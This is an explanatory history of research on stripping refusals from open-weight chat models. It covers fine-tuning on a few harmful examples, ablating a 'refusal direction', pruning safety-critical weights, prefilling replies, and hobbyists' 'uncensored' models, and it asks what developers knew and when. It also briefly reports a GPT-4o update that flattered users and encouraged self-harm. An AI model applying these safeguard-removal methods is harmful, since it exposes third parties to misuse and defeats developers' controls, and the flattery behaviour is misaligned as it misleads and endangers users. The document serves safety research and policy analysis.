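# What users of open model weights found out about safety training, and whether developers already knew

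## Safety training, open weights and the meaning of "shallow"

Companies that build AI chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud. Some of these companies also publish the model as a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter. From 2023 onwards, hobbyists and academics who had downloaded such files showed that they could remove the refusals, sometimes for a few dollars, and keep most of what made the model useful. It is hard to say whether this told the developers anything new, partly because the usual summary of the findings, that safety training is "shallow", can mean at least three things.

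### From weights to a chatbot

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Repeating the calculation, and adding one token each time, produces a reply. The numbers that determine the calculation are the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. Even a small chat model has billions of weights. Nobody writes them by hand, and none of them states a rule about fraud, so adding a refusal and removing one both mean changing these numbers.

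Training runs in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model. A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since pages of questions also occur in its training data. It has little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, and got harmful replies to about 69% of them. The chat version of the same model gave no harmful replies.

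Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples, turns the base model into an assistant. The developer may train the model to imitate sample conversations, or may use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge replies and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety training uses the same methods, but the sample conversations pair harmful requests with polite refusals, and people rate replies lower if they comply with such requests. Neither method is designed to remove what the model learned in pre-training.

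The operator of a commercial chatbot usually also runs filters that check what goes into the model and what comes out, so a refusal on a website may come from the model or from the filters.

### What downloading changes

Bengio and colleagues describe access to a model as a scale, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces, to open weights, which anyone can download. At one step in the middle, which matters for later events, some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own machines without seeing the weights.

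Someone who holds the weights can do much more. They can disable the filters, which are separate software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this trivial. They can also fine-tune the model on any data, edit or delete weights directly, read the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing a reply), and control how the reply begins. No operator monitors this or can cut off their access.

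The developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are public. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an April update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

Only one person needs the skill to remove a model's safety training, because that person can upload the result for everyone else to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this risk under "tamperability". It adds that running and fine-tuning the very largest open models still takes expertise and resources, so the danger from those models comes mostly from well-funded groups.

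### Three things "shallow" can mean

"Shallow" sometimes means easy to undo. Safety training is shallow in this sense if a little further training, or a small edit, reverses it, however much work went into it. By this definition it was still shallow in late 2025, when an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse even techniques that researchers had designed to resist tampering.

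In a second sense, safety training is shallow if it occupies a small part of the model or governs only a small part of the output. Such training can be hard to disable and still have no effect outside that part. "Shallow" has this meaning in the technical term "shallow safety alignment" ("alignment" means making a model behave as its developers intend). Qi and colleagues define the term as training that changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to start a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still uses "shallow" this way.

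The complaint may instead be that safety training leaves the underlying capabilities in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities of networks they had trained on artificial tasks. It typically added a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few steps of further training on a related task restored a capability the wrapper had hidden. Artificial tasks make a network easier to inspect, but it is unclear how far these findings apply to a commercial chat model.

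These properties often occur together, which is presumably why people confuse them, but none of them implies another. The clearest case comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter to refusing and to little else, and found about 3% of the total. Deleting those weights raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90% and left general ability largely intact, which is good evidence about where the protection is located. But the small size of that region doesn't simply explain why fine-tuning removes the protection so easily. When Wei and colleagues held those weights fixed and fine-tuned the rest, the protection withstood only minor changes to the model. They suspect that fine-tuning builds new routes around the old mechanism.

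The ease of removing safety training also does not show that a model's capabilities survive the removal. A common way to count refusals is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". If an edit damages a model so badly that it prints nonsense, this method counts the nonsense as a success because it contains none of those phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this weakness in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and add a second score for whether the content is harmful.

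The capability may also have been missing from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material with dangerous uses out of the pre-training data. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, more than ten times as many as models with defences added after pre-training. Reviewing this and similar work, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole scientific fields can give durable protection, but that filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as the tendency to refuse, does not. Removing the refusals from a model trained on such data could therefore take only minutes but release very little dangerous capability in the filtered field.

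### Five claims

Public work on removing refusals comes down to five claims.

1. A little fine-tuning removes refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, an earlier paper with the same lead author as the work on first tokens, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The share of test requests that drew the worst grade of answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. They put the developers' side of the balance at thousands or millions of examples.

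2. Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals too. In the same study, one pass over an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, with no bad intent behind it, raised that share from 5.5% to 31.8%. "Weakens" is the right verb, since most requests still did not get the worst grade of answer.

3. A small edit to the weights removes refusals without any training. Arditi and colleagues edited open chat models so that they could no longer use one direction in their activations, the refusal direction, and put the cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5. Later work, which *Minionese* (2026) reviews, found many directions that can play this part, and found that a model's internal sign of harm is separable from its refusal.

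4. Refusal depends heavily on the first words of the reply. The Llama-2 chat model that Qi and colleagues tested in 2024 began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When they made replies open with the start of a harmful answer instead, the chance of harmful content climbed from near zero to over 50%. The effect also ran the other way: a refusing phrase at the start cut the base model's harmful replies from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

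5. Capability largely survives the removal. On a broad test of knowledge, the edited version of Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 against the original's 79.9. On a test of truthfulness it dropped from 61.8 to 59.5, and Arditi and colleagues saw similar drops in their other models. They point out that this test covers misinformation and stereotypes, subjects close to those that models refuse.

The fifth claim is the easiest to overstate, because it depends heavily on what counts as capability. *Willing but Unable* (2026) reports that an edited coding model with 14 billion parameters produced valid syntax in at least 95% of cases where the original had refused and produced no code. Valid syntax shows that the edit did not wreck the model, but it doesn't show whether the code did what was requested.

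### Four grades of knowledge

Asking who "knew" one of these things is too coarse, because it doesn't separate expecting a result from demonstrating, measuring or explaining it. Someone who writes that further training will probably wear away refusals has expected the result, and someone who uploads a model that no longer refuses has demonstrated it. Researchers measure the result when they test it with controls and numbers, as in the before-and-after comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they explain it when they can name a mechanism that accounts for it.

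The grades need not come in that order or from the same people. A hobbyist can demonstrate an effect that nobody has predicted in print and that nobody explains for another year. Some claims also suit one grade better than another. A single uploaded model can demonstrate that refusals are removable, but showing that harmless fine-tuning weakens them requires counting how often models refuse before and after, because weakening is a matter of degree.

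### What laboratories knew privately

Papers, posts and uploads have dates, but private knowledge mostly does not, and AI companies have reasons to keep it private. Bengio and colleagues list some legitimate reasons for withholding information about training data, such as intellectual property and security. They add that the leading companies use internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can examine. Companies also have less creditable reasons. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains that a company can give a rosy picture without falsifying anything, by publishing the favourable results and holding back the rest, and that outsiders can hardly tell without internal records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problems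 and never published a report on them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey of what three leading companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, mentions that staff may simply not want to go through the process of writing a paper.

So a developer's silence shows neither ignorance nor concealed knowledge. A later statement that "we always knew" is also weak evidence, because it is easy to make, outsiders cannot check it, and a result tends to look obvious once it is public, even to people who are honest about what they remember.

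Dated evidence is better, such as a warning published before the finding or a safeguard that makes sense only if somebody foresaw the problem. OpenAI screened the data that customers uploaded to its fine-tuning service in 2023, so somebody there expected abuse. But the harmful examples in the 2023 study apparently passed this screening, which does not show that OpenAI knew how few examples would be enough to undo safety training. Qi and colleagues sent OpenAI their results before publishing them, which sets a latest possible date for when OpenAI knew of that particular result.

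A developer that trains its own base model has it before adding any refusals, so no document is needed to show that the developer could see the capability came first. Having the base model does not settle whether that capability would survive a stranger's attempt to remove the refusals.

### Who counts as a hobbyist

In this history, a hobbyist is someone who alters released models and publishes the results, but not as a job for an AI developer or a university. The typical hobbyist makes "uncensored models", the community's name for models trained or edited to refuse little or nothing.

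Many people fit the description badly. Andy Arditi, lead author on the refusal-direction paper, lists his affiliation as "Independent", and Oscar Obeso, who ran the experiments with him, used a student address at ETH Zürich. Their co-author Nina Panickssery is listed under Anthropic, and the paper credits her with first proposing the search for such a direction. The work began in one mentoring programme and continued in another, with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. The 2024 paper on first tokens has eight authors, three of whom worked at Google DeepMind. Neither "the public found out" nor "the laboratories knew" accurately describes either paper. An employee's name on a paper establishes that someone on the staff knew the result by the paper's date, but not that the people who decided on releases knew it.

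## What developers had published before chat-model weights spread, 2019 to 2022

By the end of 2022, AI developers had published a good deal about how further training changes a language model, but much less about whether it could stop a model from refusing requests, partly because few models had been trained to refuse. The record begins with OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which prompted questions about what strangers would do with downloaded weights.

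### Strangers with the weights

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. The other three followed in May, August and November, the largest with 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI chose this "staged release" because it feared misuse such as fake news and automated abuse on social media, and wanted time to study each size before it released the next.

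Solaiman and colleagues sorted likely abusers into three tiers. Unskilled people, curious or ideologically driven, might try to bias a model by tampering with its training data. Moderately skilled programmers might build spam tools, and state-sponsored groups might do worse. OpenAI monitored public forums used by less skilled people and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues did not expect this lack of skill to protect anyone for long, because they predicted that using a language model, for good or ill, would take less and less skill and money.

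Three researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, one of OpenAI's outside partners, tested what a motivated person could already do with GPT-2. They collected white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing, fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, and generated about 50 samples from each copy. Since nobody has a good way to score ideology, they checked which words were distinctive of each copy's output and whether software that groups texts by topic would separate the four. The ideologies separated fairly cleanly, with some slips. For example, the white-supremacist copy produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training data described that view in order to rebut it. In a small test, an existing detector of machine-written text also did much worse on output from the fine-tuned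 copies than on output from the original model.

So in 2019 OpenAI had already published a demonstration that someone with a model's weights could train it to produce harmful text using a modest number of documents. But GPT-2 was a plain language model, so the Middlebury researchers had no trained refusals to overcome.

Staged release also depends on the developer controlling the timing. Stability AI lost that control in 2022, when the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company first offered a hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

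Later that year a group at Stanford treated the harmful fine-tuning of released models as a technical problem. Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, warned that anyone could already download a large model and adapt it to any harmful use they liked. A repressive government, for instance, could train one to identify dissidents. Their answer was "task blocking", which means preparing a model before release so that adapting it to a particular harmful task is no easier than starting from nothing. To measure this, they compared two networks after an attacker had fine-tuned each as well as possible on the same number of examples:

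*advantage of the download = score of the released model − score of a network with random weights*

If the difference is zero or below, the download has saved the attacker no data.

During training, their method simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps. It then adjusts the model's starting weights so that the attacker gets a worse result, while a second objective preserves performance on the permitted task. This cycle repeats many times.

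They tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The permitted task was to name a person's profession from a short biography, and the blocked task was to identify the person's gender. They first replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a random network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. Even when the attacker could try 50 fine-tuning set-ups and keep the best, the blocked model scored almost the same as a random network at every amount of data. An older method, which tries to erase the information without rehearsing the attack, made no visible difference.

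The result is careful but covers only one tiny model and one pair of tasks, and Mitchell and colleagues call it only a first step. The defender must also know the harmful task in advance. More importantly for the history of refusals, the defence is meant to stop an attacker from teaching the model something new, whereas someone who strips the refusals from a chat model usually wants to recover an ability it already has. A defence against learning does not obviously prevent that.

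### How few examples change behaviour

The strongest early evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour came from OpenAI. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) set out to make GPT-3 respond better on sensitive subjects. They wrote down the positions they wanted it to take in eight categories, including opposition to violence and a rule against diagnosing illnesses. They then wrote 80 questions and paid a professional writer to answer them. Seventy questions covered broad topics such as history and technology, and only ten addressed areas where GPT-3 had done badly. They fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on these answers.

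Any improvement might have come just from training on good prose, so they also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They asked every model 40 test questions. Raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, and software scored it for toxicity. The models trained on the 80 answers did significantly better than the originals on both measures, and the effect was greatest in the largest models. On toxicity, the controls scored between the two. Results were more mixed for the words the models used to describe social groups, which were generally more neutral but included some new stereotypes.

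Thirty-four of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart among the 80 used in training, so the models had not just memorised answers. The training also barely affected the largest model's abilities. Of its 18 ability scores, 12 stayed within 1% of the original model's and the other six within 3%. Solaiman and Dennison wrote that they were surprised to get so far with so little data.

*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), an outside critique of GPT-3's values, says this process takes a lot of labour, time and money because it relies so heavily on people. That is fair, but those people mostly worked on deciding what the model ought to say, writing it well and judging the outcome, and the training itself was small. Someone who only wants a model to stop refusing presumably has fewer such decisions to make.

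The study suggests that training in the opposite direction would be about as easy, because fine-tuning moves a model toward whatever examples it is trained on. Solaiman and Dennison come close to saying this when they write that the method could in theory support nearly any position. But they tested only their own positions, starting from a model that nobody had trained to hold different ones. They did not try to change one of their improved models back.

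A year later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave figures for a much larger effort, in which OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's replies, and the three stages of training used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. Pre-training the largest GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (one is a day's work by a machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second). Imitating the sample answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% as much, and the reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6%. Yet contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

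These figures were good news for OpenAI because they meant that a developer could improve a model's behaviour without paying for another pre-training run. They also meant that anyone who could pay for a small fraction of the original computation could change a model by a similar amount. The figures do not include the cost of undoing such a change, which the fine-tuning studies of late 2023 estimated to be far lower still.

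### Abilities the base model already had

Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that their training seemed to bring out existing abilities more than it created new ones. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in languages other than English, although both made up a tiny share of its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting. It answered one question about code, which the researchers had picked as an illustration, about half the time.

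To make the main comparison fair to GPT-3, two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the introductory text that best got it to follow instructions. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with the winning text only 71% of the time. A well-chosen introduction could therefore get part of the benefit of fine-tuning from the base model. Solaiman and Dennison had likewise speculated that their 80 answers worked by drawing on similar text in GPT-3's pre-training data.

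However, fine-tuning at first lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, a drop that researchers call an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the drop by mixing some of the original pre-training into the later stages.

InstructGPT was not trained to refuse harmful requests. During training the contractors put helpfulness first, and the finished model usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked for respectful text, but was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse, and that they planned to explore this next.

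### Training helpfulness without refusals

Anthropic trained its models to refuse harmful requests, and it collected the data for this separately. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two groups of conversations. In the first, paid workers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the second, they tried to provoke harmful replies (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train preference models, networks that predict which reply people would prefer. Their predictions provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

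Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, scoring the harmful reply higher more often than not. A model trained mainly on harmlessness did similarly badly at judging helpfulness. Training on both sets of data largely solved this, especially in larger models, and produced assistants that helped when appropriate and politely declined harmful requests.

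Anthropic also trained assistants on the helpfulness data alone. These helpful-only models follow instructions but have had no training to refuse, and Bai and colleagues found them "far easier to red-team". By December 2022 they were a regular part of the company's method. *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, starts with a purely helpful assistant and then trains it to be harmless.

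Anthropic therefore had working assistants that did not refuse requests, and could compare them with versions that did. It could see that an assistant did not need to refuse requests to be useful. It had also measured how the full training affected ability. Assistants with 13 and 52 billion weights beat their base models on standard tests given without worked examples and matched them when the tests included some, while smaller models got worse. None of this work required removing refusals from a model.

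The worse-than-chance result was a hint that even well-meant fine-tuning could weaken refusals, since a reward for helpfulness alone would tend to count against them. But Bai and colleagues also cite research showing that larger models suffer much less from "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier learning when training moves on to something new. They thought this helped explain why their own training left abilities intact. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that a large model's refusals would survive later training as well. Their work on specialised skills did not settle the matter. They mixed summarisation into the training of preference models without harm to either, and they successfully gave safety training to models that had already learned to program. The risk lies in the opposite order, when a customer or hobbyist trains a finished assistant on something else.

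### Adding a refusal and removing one

None of these experiments took a model that refused requests and tried to make it comply. They showed that behaviour is easy to train, but without that test they could not show whether safety training leaves the underlying capability in place or overwrites it, in which case an attacker would have to teach it again. InstructGPT made it seem more likely that the capability remains, although that model did not refuse requests.

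Using the four grades of knowledge (expected, demonstrated, measured and explained), the five claims stood as follows at the end of 2022.

| Claim | Nearest published work | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A little fine-tuning removes refusals | Solaiman and Dennison shifted GPT-3's behaviour with 80 examples; Mitchell and colleagues warned of harmful fine-tuning | Expected, but only in general terms |
| Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals too | Bai and colleagues found that judging by helpfulness alone favoured harmful replies | None |
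| A small edit to the weights removes refusals | Researchers had used related edits against gender bias | None |
| Refusal depends heavily on the first words of the reply | Ouyang and colleagues improved GPT-3's answers with introductory text | None |
| Capability largely survives the removal | OpenAI and Anthropic measured how much capability survived fine-tuning | None for removal |

The technique in the third row existed before anyone applied it to refusals. Mitchell and colleagues mention earlier work that reduced gender bias with a projection, a mathematical operation that removes the part of a model's internal signal lying along chosen directions. The refusal-direction work of 2024 used a similar operation. But the earlier researchers were trying to remove an unwanted association, and their work doesn't show that anyone expected a learned refusal could be removed the same way.

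The grade in the first row is the most open to dispute. The warning about harmful fine-tuning covers any harmful use of a downloaded model, but it doesn't mention refusals, so a strict reader would withhold the grade. However, the warning appeared after OpenAI had shown that 80 examples could shift the behaviour of its largest model. Anyone who had read both papers had good reason to expect that refusals would not last long once a model's weights were public, but no basis for guessing that ten examples might be enough to remove them.

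## The first uncensored models, March to September 2023

In the spring of 2023 hobbyists began to publish chat models that they called "uncensored". The maker of the best documented ones started from a base model, which had no safety training, and took care not to teach it to refuse. These models therefore do not show that hobbyists had discovered how to remove a developer's safety training.

### How LLaMA got out

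Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models, in February 2023. It offered the weights only to approved researchers, but the full model appeared online within days, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. On 6 June Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), who led a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of the release, what it had done to prevent abuse, and what it would change now that anyone could get the model.

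The senators gave Meta a general public warning about misuse of its weights the month before it released Llama 2, LLaMA's successor. LLaMA was a base model with no trained refusals, so nobody had to remove a safeguard to use it for the abuses the senators listed, including spam, fraud, malware and harassment.

### Refusals copied from ChatGPT

Anyone who wanted to use LLaMA as a chatbot had to fine-tune it first. OpenAI had paid contractors to write sample answers for InstructGPT, but university groups and hobbyists spent less by using OpenAI's own models to generate thousands of them.

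Eric Hartford, a software engineer who was getting into machine learning, wrote about these projects on his blog. In late March he described Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA from Stanford, as an effort to train LLaMA to be like ChatGPT. He wanted the most powerful model he could customise and run on his new gaming graphics card, and chose a LLaMA with 30 billion weights. A week later he tried Vicuna, another chat model built on LLaMA, and thought it was much better than Alpaca.

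Hartford's *Uncensored Models*, a post of 15 May 2023, explains why such models refused requests. Their developers typically got training examples by asking ChatGPT questions and recording the answers. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, so some of the recorded answers were refusals. A model that learns to imitate those answers also learns when to refuse and how to word the refusal.

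His example comes from the training data of WizardLM, a third chat model built on LLaMA. The instruction is a word puzzle in which the model has to pretend to be a spy and hide the message "meet me tonight" in the last letters of some quotations about success. The recorded answer is a refusal, on the grounds that an AI assistant cannot help with illegal or unethical activities such as espionage. The puzzle is harmless, and a model trained on enough answers like this one would presumably refuse other harmless requests too. WizardLM's developers could have produced such a model without intending it to refuse them.

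### Hartford's reasons

Hartford does not object to refusals in general. He calls OpenAI's choices "pretty good" for general purposes, and thinks a popular public chatbot is clearly right to resist explaining how to build bombs. He also points out that refusals protect the company running the chatbot, both legally and politically. But he wants other models to exist alongside such services, and gives four reasons.

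One of his reasons is political. He thinks ChatGPT broadly follows American popular culture and law, with a liberal lean, and that people of other countries, parties and religions deserve models of their own. He also thinks refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderous characters, erotic role-play, or satisfying curiosity about a dangerous subject. He argues that a model on his own computer should do what he wants, just as his toaster and car do. Lastly, he wants alignment to be "composable", so that people can add whatever values they like to a neutral starting point. That requires a model that follows instructions but has not yet learned anyone's values.

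The law limits what people may do even with cars they own, which weakens the ownership argument. Hartford answers that users are responsible for whatever the model produces, but this may not satisfy someone worried about harm to third parties.

The fourth reason is the most interesting here because Anthropic already worked this way, starting from a helpful-only model and adding harmlessness later. Hartford was asking for the same starting point outside a laboratory. QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, the download page for one of his models, gives providing that starting point as the model's purpose and names reinforcement learning from human feedback as one way to add alignment later. However, people who downloaded the model could use it without adding any alignment.

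He removed all the refusals and biased answers he could find in WizardLM's training data, then repeated the original training on what was left. Training the smallest version took a little over a day on rented machines.

Someone using an anonymous account had already filtered Vicuna's training data before Hartford tried this. Hartford, who doesn't claim to have been first, rewrote their filter to work on WizardLM's data. Vicuna was new in early April, so the earlier work probably dates from the six weeks or so before his post.

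### Omitting refusals and removing them

Hartford used the recipe for WizardLM to train LLaMA, which had never learned ChatGPT's refusals, on data from which most of those refusals were missing. He did not alter the finished WizardLM, which did refuse requests, so these models are not evidence that a stranger can remove the safety training from a released model.

Hartford demonstrated where the copied refusals came from. He kept the rest of the data and followed the original procedure as closely as he could, so if the new model complied with more requests, the dropped examples were the likely cause. That is a sensible design for an experiment, but he did not count refusals before and after, and because he also dropped "biased" answers, he changed more than one thing at a time. As evidence, he suggests that readers ask the model for obscene insults, which ChatGPT declined to write, and tells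 them they will find it "much more compliant".

He also put a useful chat model with few refusals within anyone's reach, since his models were free to download.

We can learn little from this about reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had used that method on ChatGPT, but WizardLM and its relatives learned to refuse only by imitating ChatGPT's answers. Refusals learned by imitation might be easier to remove than the originals, or just as hard. Hartford's method can't show which, because it starts from the base model and leaves the safety training out, so it would work even if safety training were impossible to remove.

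When a developer publishes a base model alongside the chat version, as Meta did with Llama 2, anyone who wants an uncensored assistant can train one from the base model. This takes more work than fine-tuning the chat model on a few harmful examples, but the chat version's refusals only hold back people who can't or won't do that work.

Leaving out the refusals did not remove all reluctance either. Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-33B-V1.0-Uncensored*, the undated page for a later model of Hartford's, warns that LLaMA "has inherent ethical beliefs", so no model built on it can be truly uncensored. "Beliefs" is a loose word and Hartford offers no test, but the remark fits the later finding that even plain Llama-2-7B did not give harmful replies to every harmful instruction. One possible explanation is that base models learn from text in which people often disapprove of crime and cruelty. Another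 is that Hartford's filter missed some refusals and the model learned from those.

The same page lists scores on standard tests, including 59.36 on a broad test of knowledge. It does not list scores for the WizardLM model that Hartford retrained, so readers cannot tell from it whether his version lost or gained any ability.

### Meta's thousand examples

In the same month as Hartford's post, a group based mostly at Meta published a theory of fine-tuning that would have made his results unsurprising. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 from websites where people answer questions, give instructions or write stories. They wrote another 200 themselves, in the uniform style of a helpful assistant, and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

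Zhou and colleagues then gave 300 new prompts to their model, LIMA, and to five others, and asked paid workers whether they preferred LIMA's answer or another model's. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of Alpaca that the researchers had trained from the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers by hand and judged half excellent and six failures.

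Zhou and colleagues offered an explanation that they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It has two parts:

- A model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training.
- Alignment teaches it which style or format to use with users.

If so, they reasoned, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. They used "alignment" to mean all assistant training, and refusals were a very small part of that.

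LIMA's training data did include some refusals. Thirteen of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and for these the researchers wrote answers that declined all or part of the request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. A base model also doesn't comply with every harmful request, so measuring the effect of the 13 examples would require scoring the same model trained without them.

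The hypothesis comes close to predicting that safety training can be removed without loss of capability. If assistant training mostly selects a style, a model trained to refuse should keep the knowledge it acquired in pre-training, and that knowledge should still be there when someone changes the style back. Safety training would be "shallow" in the sense that it leaves the capability in place. And if 13 examples can do much to add refusals, it would be surprising if removing those refusals took millions. Zhou and colleagues did not draw either conclusion. They studied how little fine-tuning a developer needs to build a good assistant, and they did not try to undo any training.

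LIMA also overstated its evidence. It said its results "strongly suggest" that pre-training supplies almost all of a model's knowledge, but it mostly measured whether people liked the answers, and people can prefer a well-organised answer in a helpful tone even when the model that wrote it is no more capable. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested the claim more rigorously. It compared models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific models did far better at those tasks, so fine-tuning can evidently improve more than a model's style.

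That counts against the claim that fine-tuning teaches only style. It counts much less against the idea that refusal training leaves knowledge in place, because fine-tuning can make a model better at mathematics even if training it to refuse erases nothing. *LIMA* therefore raises the grade of the claim that capability survives the removal of refusals only to "expected", meaning that a reader could derive the claim from the hypothesis.

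Most of the people who wrote *LIMA* worked at Meta, and they published it about two months before Meta released Llama 2 with a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests. Some of Meta's own researchers had therefore already argued in print that training of this general kind was superficial. The paper does not show whether the people who approved Llama 2's release had read it, or what they thought of its argument.

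### Laboratory staff on released models

In July 2023, 24 people from universities, policy institutes and AI companies proposed rules for the most capable AI systems. Their paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), focused on models that might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a disastrous cyberattack. It gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly, "enabling circumvention of safeguards".

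That last phrase is the closest thing in the paper's summary to a statement about removing refusals, but "safeguards" could mean trained refusals or just the filters around a hosted model. The phrase also includes no estimate of how hard they would be to circumvent.

Elsewhere Anderljung and colleagues treat safety training as a real protection. For a model that is too risky to release without restriction but not risky enough to keep private, one option they suggest is to release it with safeguards, such as more training to make it avoid risky instructions. This is reasonable advice if people can only use the model through the company's website, but if the weights are open, it depends on whether strangers can undo the training. They also recommend that developers repeat their risk assessments if new ways of enhancing a released model are discovered, though by then developers can't recall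 open weights.

Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other 18 authors included more staff from both companies and one person from Microsoft. None listed Meta as an affiliation. The paper carries a notice that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it and that their employers do not necessarily endorse the paper. It is therefore good evidence that staff at several leading laboratories were discussing the problem by the summer of 2023, but not of what any laboratory believed. It also gives a fair idea of how urgent they thought the problem was, since they judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety.

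OpenAI screened customers' fine-tuning data in 2023, which was a more specific sign that a laboratory expected abuse. But this precaution only works when the company runs the fine-tuning itself, and Meta could not inspect what people did with LLaMA or Llama 2 on their own computers.

### Llama 2 at the Senate

Llama 2 gave outsiders a much better test of safety training than WizardLM had. Meta had trained the chat version for safety, including with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so anyone who got it to comply with harmful requests would be undoing a developer's work, not just choosing not to copy it.

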